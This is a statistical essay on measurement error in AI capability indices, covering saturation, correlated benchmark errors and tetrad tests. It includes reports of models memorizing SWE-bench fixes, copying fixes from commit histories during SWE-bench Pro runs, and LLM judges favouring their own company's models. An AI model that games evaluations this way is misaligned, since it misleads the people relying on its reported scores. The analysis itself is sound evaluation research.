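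In a separate analysis, Epoch AI drew random samples from the observed scores, refitted the index to each sample and took the middle 90% of the results. This gave an interval for the average score of models at a given ECI, and individual models can fall well outside it. In Epoch's data, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking had similar ECIs (135.4 and 136.3), but they scored 58% and 29% on the same set of competition mathematics problems.

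The current version reports a 90% *credible interval*, the range that contains a model's capability with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because they define the scale, and every other interval is relative to them. If Epoch had misjudged the distance between these two models by 10%, a model at 166 would move by about 1.6 points and a model at 164 by about 1.4, so the gap between them would change by only 0.2. Overlapping intervals therefore don't establish that two models far above GPT-5 are tied, and Epoch would need to calculate the uncertainty of the gap itself.

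### Saturation and precision

On an S-shaped curve, a benchmark's loading depends on the model. If the expected score is μ, one more ECI point raises it by about

slope × μ × (1 − μ)

The loading, which is the slope of the curve, is largest at a score of 50% and approaches zero at both ends. Dividing the noise in the score by the loading gives the error in ECI points, so the estimate is less precise where the curve is flatter.

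When two benchmarks have the same difficulty, the one with the steeper slope separates models better near that difficulty and worse far above it. Epoch's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. For a model at 145.4, one more ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. For a model at 165, it adds 0.3 points on ARC-AGI, where the expected score is already 98%, and 1.1 on WeirdML, where it is 83%.

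Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability, which is true for strong models. A weak model scores near zero on all the hard benchmarks, so easier ones are more informative about it. The current index therefore includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

A benchmark can become much less precise near its maximum score. For FrontierMath Tier 4, an informal calculation with Epoch's public code converts a score of 50% into an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% into 176 ± 4. This calculation assumes that scores scatter by the same number of points everywhere around the curve relating them to ECI, so the wider error at 95% comes entirely from the curve being flatter there.

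We can check this by inverting the S-curve, which gives slope × (capability − difficulty) = ln(μ/(1 − μ)). This is 0 at a score of 50% and 2.94 at 95%. The two readings are 14.4 ECI points apart, so the slope is 2.94/14.4, or 0.204. At 50%, one ECI point changes the score by 0.204 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5.1 percentage points, so an error of 0.75 ECI points implies scatter of 3.8 percentage points. At 95%, one ECI point changes the score by only 0.97 percentage points, so the same scatter produces an error of 3.9 ECI points.

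Scores probably scatter less near the ceiling, where there is little room to vary. Epoch's current model makes the scatter proportional to √(μ(1 − μ)), which reduces the loss of precision:

| Score | ECI reading | Points of score per ECI point | Error with constant scatter | Error with Epoch's scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161.6 | 5.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 168.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 176.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
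| 97.6% | 179.7 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 |

Even the 0.75 at the midpoint is probably too small. If a model solves half of 43 problems and half of the sampling variance comes from randomness in its answers, that randomness alone gives the score a standard error of 5.4 points, more than the 3.8 used in the calculation. Most models have scored near zero on problems this hard. Scores that low vary little between runs, so including them would lower the noise estimate.

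On this curve, the 97.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra would imply an ECI of about 180, well above its overall ECI of 166. The gap is more than five times the error in the implied ECI if we use Epoch's scatter, but less than twice the error if we use constant scatter.

But the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Astra's score is for the corrected problem set, and correcting faulty problems can change both the difficulty and the slope. The calculation also came before Astra, when there were few if any scores to determine the top of the curve. Ho and colleagues warn that this probably makes the index overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, which would make a high score on one look too impressive. The 180 also depends on mathematics alone, while the 166 covers many subjects. Lee gave Astra 170 in mathematics.

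Small differences in score near the ceiling also change the reading a lot. Astra's reading would have been 176 if it had solved one fewer problem, and infinite if it had solved them all. Epoch's current method records a perfect score as 99.9%, which would give 195 on this curve.

Precision weighting keeps imprecise readings from dominating the estimate. Suppose the other benchmarks alone put Astra at 166 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding a reading of 180 with a standard deviation of 8 would raise the estimate by only 0.8 points.

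### Why frontier models can still be measured more precisely

The strongest models had the most certain estimates on Zhu's capability scale, although he had expected the reverse because of benchmark saturation. The median standard error fell from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest fifth. It was also about half as large for models from 2026 (0.097) as for models from 2024 (0.197).

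Estimates for frontier models are more certain mainly because developers and independent testers run these models on more benchmarks. Precisions add up when scores are combined, so many imprecise scores can give a more certain estimate than a few precise ones. In Zhu's data, accounting for the number of scores per model raised the explained share of the variation in standard errors from 13% to 69%. The older and less prominent models, which few people had tested, had the least certain estimates.

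However, Zhu's statistical model doesn't account for the loss of precision at the ceiling. It converts each score to ln(μ/(1 − μ)) and assumes equal noise for every score on that scale. The conversion stretches differences near 100% by exactly as much as the S-curve compresses them, so a score of 97% gets the same weight as a score of 50% on the same benchmark. Under this model, the error would be 0.75 in every row of the table above.

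Extra tests compensate less under other assumptions about noise. With Epoch's scatter, it would take about five benchmarks on which a model scores 95% to provide as much information about its capability as one similar benchmark on which it scores 50%. With constant scatter, it would take 28. Zhu's result is good evidence that coverage matters, but frontier models may have larger errors than his figures suggest if most of their scores are near the maximum.

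### How the treatment of error changes an estimate

Zhu built his capability scale to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. The average posted price of models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logarithms, while their average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the whole period. The estimated fall therefore depends on how much buyers pay for extra capability, which is the slope of price on capability.

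The table compares his results with random draws from each estimate's plausible range, with shrinkage toward each month's average, and with no correction for error. The shrinkage is strongest for the least precise estimates.

| Treatment | Median slope of price on capability | Annual fall in log price (95% interval) | Fall per year | Annual fall in log price without six suspect benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
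| Random draws | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 40% | 0.34 |
| Shrinkage | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 53% | 0.35 |
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 59% | 0.38 |

Zhu decided in advance to use the random draws as his main method, but they flatten the slope, so the estimate of 0.51 with all benchmarks included is probably too low. Shrinkage is better justified, but its result depends on the average it pulls the estimates toward. Using one average for all models lowers the rate from 0.75 to 0.63, and using a trend over time raises it to 0.79. Zhu doesn't claim to know which treatment is right.

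The last column of the table shows an equally large source of uncertainty. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on Zhu's scale, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because questions had leaked into training data. Removing the six hardly affected the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. Without any correction for error, the slope of price on capability roughly halved, and the estimated fall in prices dropped from 0.89 to 0.38. With random draws, the drop from 0.51 to 0.34 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

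The distances on Epoch's scale need similar caution. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modeling assumptions determine the size of these intervals, as they do for IQ. Zhu's result supports the objection. His scale and Epoch's rank 504 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but they draw on much of the same data, and two scales can rank models in almost the same order while putting different distances between them.

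## What happens to the calculation if the benchmarks share errors?

If questions from both A and B leak into some developers' training data, those developers' models will score above their true capability on both benchmarks. The two-benchmark split will then count part of that shared error as signal.

Let c be the covariance of the two errors, Cov(e(A), e(B)). The split assumed that c is zero. If it isn't, but the loadings are equal and the errors are still unrelated to capability, then

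Cov(A, B) = Var(S) + c

For the 40 models in the running example, the covariance of the scores is 80. If the covariance of the errors, c, is 15, the signal variance is 65. The total variances are still 100 and 120, so the noise variance rises from 20 to 35 for A and from 40 to 55 for B. Reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.65 for A and from 0.67 to 0.54 for B. The correlation between the errors is only 15/√(35 × 55), or 0.34, but the original calculation underestimated A's noise variance by 43%.

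We can't detect a shared error by looking at the models on which A and B disagree, because an error that adds 10 points to both of a model's scores cancels when we subtract one from the other. The variance of A − B is 35 + 55 − 2 × 15 = 60, the same as without the shared error.

Using B as an instrumental variable doesn't avoid the problem either. In the earlier example, the covariance between B and the number of customer requests resolved was 160. Dividing it by 80 gave a slope of 2 requests per point of capability. If only 65 of the 80 is signal, the true slope is 160/65, or about 2.5.

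### The effect on one model's estimate

The model that scored 12 points above average on A and 4 above average on B had an estimated capability of 8.0. That calculation treated the two scores as separate pieces of evidence, which they aren't if their errors are related. The general formula, again with scores measured from their averages, is

estimate = Var(S) × [(Var(B) − Cov(A, B)) × A + (Var(A) − Cov(A, B)) × B] / [Var(A) × Var(B) − Cov(A, B)²]

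With a signal variance of 65, the estimate is 65 × (40 × 12 + 20 × 4)/5,600 = 6.5. Its standard deviation rises from 3.4 to 4.4, so the 95% interval now runs from −2.2 to 15.2. The chance that the model is better than average falls from about 99% to 93%.

Every term in the formula except Var(S) comes directly from the scores. A still gets twice the weight of B, but the shared error multiplies every model's estimate by 65/80, or about 0.81. Models that took both tests therefore stay in the same order, but the estimated gaps between them shrink and the order becomes less certain.

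### The range that two benchmarks allow

A and B can't determine c, but they do limit it. The correlation between the errors has to be between −1 and 1, so c² can't exceed the product of the two noise variances. Writing V for the signal variance,

(80 − V)² ≤ (100 − V) × (120 − V)

The V² terms cancel, leaving 60V ≤ 5,600, so the signal variance V could be anything from 0 to 93.3. Every row of this table fits the same scores exactly.

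| Error covariance c | Signal variance | Noise in A | Noise in B | Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Estimate for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13.3 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 9.3 |
| −10 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 65 | 35 | 55 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 0 | 100 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

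A negative c means that something pushes a model's two scores in opposite directions. If A rewards short answers and B rewards long explanations, training a model to be brief will raise its score on A and lower its score on B. The scores then agree less than they would if the errors were independent, so the usual split underestimates the signal. In the top row of the table, B's error is always twice as large as A's and in the opposite direction, so averaging the scores with two thirds of the weight on A would cancel the errors completely.

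In the bottom row, all the models are equally capable and A and B agree only because they share errors. That isn't believable for a group that includes both old and new models, but it is harder to dismiss near the frontier. In the earlier example of frontier models, the covariance between A and B was only 15. If a shared error covariance of 15 also applied to that group, it would account for the whole correlation of 0.34, and the scores would give no evidence that the models differ in capability.

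Repeating the benchmarks narrows the range of possible signal variance only a little. In the earlier calculation, 10 points of A's variance and 12 points of B's came from differences between replicates. If researchers vary the two benchmarks independently, those points can't be part of a shared error, and the maximum signal variance falls from 93.3 to 87.4. The minimum is still zero, because leaked questions affect every run.

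### Why a third benchmark isn't enough

Suppose the researchers add a benchmark, C, with a loading of 0.6 and errors unrelated to those of A and B. The covariance of C with A is 0.6 × 65 = 39, and its covariance with B is the same, which confirms that A and B have equal loadings.

But C doesn't reveal the shared error. If all three benchmarks had unrelated errors, the signal variance in A would be

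Cov(A, B) × Cov(A, C)/Cov(B, C) = 80 × 39/39 = 80

This is the same wrong answer as before. The method also underestimates C's signal variance as 39 × 39/80, or 19.0, when the true value is 0.6² × 65, or 23.4. C looks noisier than it is because it lacks the error that A and B share.

Adjusting for C doesn't isolate the shared error either. Researchers could remove the part of A and B that C predicts and check whether the remainders still correlate, but C measures capability imperfectly, so some capability is left in both remainders. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2016) shows that measures of a single factor remain correlated after such an adjustment unless one of them measures the factor perfectly. If C has a variance of 40, the remaining correlation between A and B is 0.59 with the shared error and 0.38 without it, so a positive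 correlation doesn't show that A and B share errors.

### Triple collocation in the earth sciences

Earth scientists call the three-instrument method *triple collocation*. Stoffelen (1998), in *Scatterometry*, applied it to ocean winds, using buoys, a satellite radar and a weather forecasting model. With three instruments, he could estimate both the loadings and the noise. The buoys had the largest errors, about 2 meters per second compared with 1.1 for the forecasts, even though researchers often treated buoy readings as the truth.

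Stoffelen described unrelated errors as essential to the method, but he had to make one exception. A buoy measures wind at a single point, the radar averages it over about 50 kilometers, and the forecasting model is coarser still. The buoy and the radar therefore both pick up local variations that the forecast misses. If S is the large-scale wind, these variations are a shared error, although a sailor near the buoy would count them as signal. Stoffelen couldn't determine the size of this error from the three instruments, so he took a value from an earlier study. *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen, 2012) gives the correction as the three-instrument formula minus the shared error variance. In the running example this is 80 − 15 = 65, but the 15 has to be known in advance.

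An unrecognized shared error can make good and bad instruments look alike. Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*, simulated three instruments with noise variances of 1, 3 and 3. When the two noisier ones had an error covariance of 1, the method estimated a noise variance of 2 for all three. That was twice the true value for the best instrument and too low for the other two.

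The same problem occurs outside simulations, in soil moisture measurements. Yilmaz and Crow (2014), in *Evaluation Of Assumptions In Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis*, tested the method at four sites with extensive ground instruments and found that it generally underestimated the true random error, mainly because the errors of different products were correlated.

Instruments can share errors even when they work in very different ways. *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products* (Balasubramaniam and Ruf, 2025) compared about 2 million matched wind measurements from three kinds of satellite sensor and a weather model. The errors of all the sensors were correlated, possibly because developers had calibrated the sensors against the same reference data. However, the study defined each sensor's error as its difference from the weather model, so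 any mistake in the model appears in every sensor's error. The true correlations may therefore be smaller than the ones it found.

### Four benchmarks and Spearman's tetrads

A fourth benchmark can expose the shared error. Suppose D has a loading of 0.8 and its errors are unrelated to those of the other three. Its covariance is 52 with A, 52 with B and 31.2 with C. There are three ways to divide the four benchmarks into two pairs, and for each we can multiply the covariances of the pairs:

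Cov(A, B) × Cov(C, D) = 80 × 31.2 = 2,496

Cov(A, C) × Cov(B, D) = 39 × 52 = 2,028

Cov(A, D) × Cov(B, C) = 52 × 39 = 2,028

If the benchmarks had only capability in common, the three products would be equal, because each would contain all four loadings once and the signal variance twice. The larger first product shows that A and B, or C and D, share something else. If the researchers know that C and D are clean, they can calculate the signal without using the contaminated covariance between A and B:

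Cov(A, C) × Cov(A, D)/Cov(C, D) = 39 × 52/31.2 = 65

The shared error covariance is therefore 80 − 65 = 15.

The difference between two of these products is called a *tetrad*. Spearman used tetrads to test whether a single general factor could explain people's scores on different mental tests. According to *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013), he and others believed that if all the tetrads were zero, there had to be a single factor. Heywood proved in 1931 that this isn't always true. For example, all the tetrads can be zero even when the covariances imply that a benchmark's signal variance is larger than its total variance, which would make its noise variance negative.

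The test works for any loadings and any distribution of errors, but *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) points out that the test relies on a linear relationship between the scores and the underlying factor. Benchmark scores follow S-shaped curves. If two benchmarks saturate at about the same level of capability, their scores flatten together, which can look like a shared error. Researchers should convert the scores to a scale on which they rise roughly linearly with capability before running the test.

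### What the tetrads can't tell us

Unequal products don't identify the pair that shares an error. The same six covariances would arise if A and B shared no error and C and D had an error covariance of 5.85. The signal variance in A would then be 80. To choose between 65 and 80, researchers need outside information, such as the fact that A and B use the same grader.

Earth scientists use this kind of information when they have more than three sources. *Reforming Triple Collocation* argues that with that many sources, the assumption of unrelated errors will almost certainly fail. It proposes sorting the sources into categories and allowing some of the errors within a category to be fully correlated. AI researchers could similarly sort benchmarks by harness, grader or source of questions.

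The test also can't distinguish a shared error from a shared skill. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) notes that exactly two of the three products match when one factor drives two measures and another factor drives the other two. The mathematics and coding benchmarks in the earlier factor analysis have this pattern, with products of 8,448, 6,400 and 6,400. Poor overall fit is just as ambiguous. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the first factor model of language models, by Burnell and colleagues, scored 0.70 on a fit index where 0.90 is considered acceptable. The low score means that the model failed to explain some of the correlations, but it doesn't show that shared errors caused them.

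Equal products can be misleading too. Suppose A, B and C all run in one harness that favors certain models, and only D runs separately. The harness adds 15 to the covariance between A and B, and 9 to the covariance of each with C, in proportion to C's loading. All three products are now 2,496, so the benchmarks pass the test, but the formula again gives a signal variance of 80 instead of 65. To expose the error, researchers need at least two benchmarks from outside the harness that don't share errors with each other.

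If an error affects all the benchmarks in proportion to their loadings, comparing them cannot reveal it. In the extreme case that Zwieback and colleagues give, five instruments that all make the same mistake produce identical readings, just as five perfect instruments would. The usual model of a general factor, as *AI Cartography* (2026) describes it, attributes all the systematic variance that benchmarks share to one ability, so it would treat an error common to the whole suite as capability.

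Shared errors make high correlations between benchmarks hard to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai and Ho, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks labeled with different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed on how the models ranked as closely as benchmarks with the same label did. Either a strong general capability or an error that affected all the benchmarks would produce this result.

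### How many models the test needs

These examples treat the covariances as known, but in practice they must be estimated. Suppose C and D have variances of 40 and 60. With 40 models, the estimated error covariance of 15 has a standard error of about 13, so the data would be compatible with no shared error. Detecting it reliably would take more than 200 models, each with scores on all four benchmarks.

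Data like that are rare. In the scores that Zhu collected, different benchmarks covered different subsets of the models, and the correlations left over after fitting his capability scale were too sparse for a factor analysis. Earth scientists have much larger samples. By Zwieback and colleagues' formula, estimating each noise variance to within 10% takes about 500 samples for three equally noisy instruments with unrelated errors. With 40 samples, the typical error would be about 35%.

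Adding benchmarks creates more tests, and so more false alarms. Twelve benchmarks produce 990 tetrads to check, and about 50 of them would fail by chance at the usual 5% level. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* describes the standard remedy, which is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With only 40 models, this stricter threshold would miss most shared errors of the size in this example.

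### The limit on averaging

Shared errors also limit how much researchers gain by averaging more benchmarks. Suppose a suite has n benchmarks like A, each with a noise variance v, and the errors on any two of them correlate at ρ. The error in their average has a variance of

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If v is 35 and the error covariance is 15, then ρ is 15/35, or 0.43, and the error variance is 15 + 20/n. The last column of this table is the reliability researchers would calculate if they assumed the errors were unrelated.

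| Benchmarks averaged | Error variance | Equivalent number of independent benchmarks | True reliability | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 17 | 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 15 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent information sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. When all the errors are equally large and equally correlated, that number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two errors. If the errors on 41 benchmarks, the number in Epoch's index, all had a correlation of only 0.1, the benchmarks would be worth about eight independent ones.

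A benchmark from outside the suite can therefore reduce error more than many from inside it. Averaging ten benchmarks from the suite leaves an error variance of 17, and adding more from the suite could never bring it below 15. Adding one outside benchmark with the same noise variance of 35, but with unrelated errors, reduces the error variance from 17 to 11.4 if the new benchmark gets about a third of the weight.

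## Do benchmarks in a shared suite have correlated errors?

Some probably do, although the size of the effect among frontier models is unknown. The most detailed evidence comes from open models on a single leaderboard, where answers to questions from different benchmarks stayed correlated even after researchers accounted for general capability. Shared errors or shared skills could explain the remaining correlation.

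A fault that exists in both benchmarks doesn't always cause a shared error. It has to change some models' scores more than others', and it has to affect the same models on both benchmarks. Suppose half of the 40 models in the running example trained on leaked questions from both A and B, which added 7.75 points to their scores on each. If the leaks are no more common among capable models, the covariance of the errors is

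c = (share with the leak) × (share without it) × (gain on A) × (gain on B) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.75 × 7.75 = 15

This is the shared error from the previous section. If all 40 models had trained on the leaked questions, c would be zero, because every score would rise by the same amount. It would also be zero if the models that had seen A's questions were no more likely than the other models to have seen B's.

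### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, had both leaked answers and faulty tests. It contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The fix counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and rejected the faulty ones.

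OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) still had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

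The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all of them are impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacks this knowledge can score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Models had some information that the task descriptions left out, because the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. On one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it.

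OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or specific details of it, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the clearest cases.

The experiment shows that models from three companies had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI published examples instead of a rate for each model, so we can't tell whether the leaks changed their ranking. If the three had memorized the same number of fixes, the leaks wouldn't affect comparisons between them, although all three would look too strong compared with a model that had memorized none.

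### Which faults carry over to SWE-bench Pro?

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes Pro as a harder benchmark of similar design, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. But later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

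The memorized fixes are mostly a problem with Verified. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization on Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. A model that gained six points on Verified from memory would probably gain much less on Pro. Most of this error therefore doesn't add to the covariance between the two benchmarks, and the two-benchmark split would correctly count it as noise in Verified.

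Both benchmarks have faulty tests because both take their tasks from real software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, this made many of Pro's tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. A test that every model fails doesn't affect how the models compare. Faulty tests cause a shared error only if, on both benchmarks, the same models are better than others at guessing what the original programmers did. This is plausible, since a model trained on more open-source code would have learned more about programmers' naming habits. Researchers could check this by comparing models' scores on the faulty tasks alone.

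Pro had another leak that depended on how the models ran. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. This distorts comparisons because only some models did it. Any other benchmark that left commit histories accessible to the models would share this error.

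### Shared questions, graders and reporting choices

Benchmarks can also share questions. MMLU-Pro, for example, extends MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so a model that had memorized MMLU could have an advantage on both. The overlap is documented, but the size of any error it causes is not.

A shared harness, the software that runs a model on a benchmark, could cause errors across a whole suite. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by more than 35 points depending on the harness. If one harness ran ten benchmarks and often failed to recognize one model's way of formatting answers, that model would lose marks on all ten.

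The same applies to a language model that grades several benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others. These judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves and lowered the scores of stronger ones. In some cases, the inflation was larger for models from the judge's own company.

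An invented example shows why. Suppose a judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60% correctly, all of them questions the judge also got right. Both are wrong on another 20%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, the judge marks those answers correct and gives the model 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 72%. An equally accurate model from the judge's own family might give the same wrong answer to 80% of them and score 76%.

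A stronger model that answers 90% correctly, including everything the judge got right, would score only 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 86%, because the judge rejects correct answers it doesn't know. The judge therefore shrinks the true gap between the strong and weak models from 30 points to 14, which lowers the benchmark's loading. The four extra points for the judge's own family could recur on every benchmark it grades, which would make them a shared error.

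Developers also choose which scores to publish. Suppose half of the developers in the running example run each benchmark three times, with different wording and fresh answers, and publish the best result, while the others run it once. The error that changes between replicates has a variance of 10 on A and 12 on B, so the best of three is on average 2.7 points too high on A and 2.9 on B. The error covariance is then 0.25 × 2.7 × 2.9, or about 2. This is small compared with a signal variance of 80, but less so compared with the 15 for frontier models. Choosing the best of several harnesses could have a much larger effect.

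OpenAI's move from Verified to Pro shows that developers change which benchmarks they report. It isn't evidence of selective reporting, because OpenAI gave good reasons for the change. Showing selective reporting would require the scores that developers decided not to publish.

### Six benchmarks on one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* comes closest to directly testing for shared errors. It uses data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The data cover 4,287 models submitted by March 2025 and about 88 million answers to individual questions.

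The leaderboard used one harness to run six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and MATH Level 5 tests high-school mathematics. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of reasoning problems, MuSR tests reasoning that combines several pieces of information, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

Unlike total scores, answers to individual questions let researchers see whether a model does unexpectedly well on many of A's questions at once.

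The *bifactor model* uses this information. It assumes that two abilities affect the answer to each question:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × general ability + b × benchmark-specific ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch's index. General ability affects every question in the suite, while each benchmark-specific ability affects only the questions on one benchmark. a and b set how much a question depends on general and specific ability. The model assumes that all these abilities are unrelated. In the running example, general ability would account for 80 of A's 100 units of variance. Of the other 20, 6 come from differences between runs with the same questions and wording. The remaining 14 would count as A's specific ability if their source affects many of A's questions, whether that source is skill, the choice of wording or a fixed flaw.

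An error that affects all six benchmarks alike would look like general ability in the bifactor model. The model has no factor for an error shared by only two or three benchmarks, so that error would show up as an unexplained correlation between questions from different benchmarks.

*AI Cartography* compares the bifactor model with five alternatives. The researchers drew a small random sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six models, and repeated this 400 times.

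| Structure | Assumption | Fit to correlations (CFI) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability explains everything | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | General ability acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities, related in any pattern | 0.80 | 0.73 |
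| Bifactor | General ability plus six unrelated specific abilities | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the specific abilities may be related | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a structure explains the correlations than the assumption that no two questions are related. A perfect fit scores 1. The AUC is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

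None of the structures reaches a CFI of 0.95, the usual standard for a good fit. The bifactor model does meet the standard on RMSEA, another common fit index, with a value of 0.05 against a limit of 0.06. *AI Cartography* cautions that such cutoffs come from studies with far fewer models.

### The correlations that remained

For each pair of questions, the researchers estimated how much of the correlation each structure failed to explain. Under every structure, questions from different benchmarks were generally more correlated than predicted. We would expect this if some benchmarks shared errors.

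The most significant exception was the pair IFEval and MuSR, whose questions were less closely related than predicted. *AI Cartography* also estimates how each ability differs between types of model, after adjusting for size and contributor. Models labeled as using a chat template, which presents each prompt as part of a conversation, were 1.82 units higher on IFEval's specific ability and 1.03 units lower on MuSR's. Tuning models to follow instructions may therefore raise their scores on IFEval and lower them on MuSR, which would make c negative for this pair.

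The IFEval result was very consistent across samples of questions, but the MuSR result varied by about as much as the effect. The chat-template label is also ambiguous, because it may reflect how someone ran a model as well as how its developer trained it. Following instructions is a real skill, so this is an error only for someone who wants to measure general capability.

The same ambiguity affects all the unexplained correlations. Suppose the models differ in some trait z that the structure leaves out, and that z affects two questions with strengths b₁ and b₂. The unexplained covariance between the questions is then

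b₁ × b₂ × Var(z)

This works like the formula for leaked questions, and it holds whatever z is. It could be an error, such as a habit of formatting answers in a way that the harness recognizes, or it could be an ability. For example, BBH and MuSR both test reasoning, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro both require specialized knowledge. *AI Cartography* acknowledges that its test detects unexplained correlation without identifying the cause.

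The benchmark labels explain only part of the pattern. The researchers shuffled the labels, so that each "benchmark" became a random mix of questions, and fitted the structures again. The bifactor model's CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the 0.76 for a single general factor. Nearly half of its advantage over the single factor therefore didn't depend on the real benchmark groupings. The extra factors may have fitted patterns that cut across benchmarks, or just noise.

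### Is the correlated model overfitted?

The correlated bifactor model lets the benchmark-specific abilities correlate, as they would if pairs of benchmarks shared errors. It fit the correlations best, and it fit significantly better than the ordinary bifactor model in every sample of questions. But it predicted held-out answers much worse, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.95 for the ordinary model. *AI Cartography* prefers the ordinary model partly for this reason, since a flexible model can fit accidental patterns in the data.

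However, the prediction test reveals little about shared errors. In the structure with independent factors, the six benchmarks have nothing in common, which is clearly wrong, yet its AUC was also 0.95. A model's other answers on the same benchmark are apparently enough to predict its next one, so a structure can do well on this test while being completely wrong about how the benchmarks are related.

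Overfitting also seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, because six specific abilities have only 15 correlations between them and each fit used about 3,000 models. The cause could instead be a problem in estimating the correlated structures or in calculating each model's abilities from them.

Another table in *AI Cartography* supports the same conclusion. It gives the structure with correlated factors a median AUC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing, but a median prediction error of 0.25. The structure with independent factors has the same error but an AUC of 0.90. It is hard to see how predictions of such different quality could have the same average error. The low AUC is therefore weak evidence against correlations between the benchmark-specific abilities.

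### Where the differences between scores come from

*AI Cartography* also uses *generalizability theory*, which divides the variance of scores among several sources at once. The sources are the benchmark, the contributor (mainly the account that submitted the model), the architecture (the underlying model family and its generation) and the deployment type (such as whether the model is tuned for chat). Each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect for each source, an effect for each combination of sources, and a residual.

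The last column of the table leaves out the average difficulty of each benchmark, which has no effect on comparisons between models.

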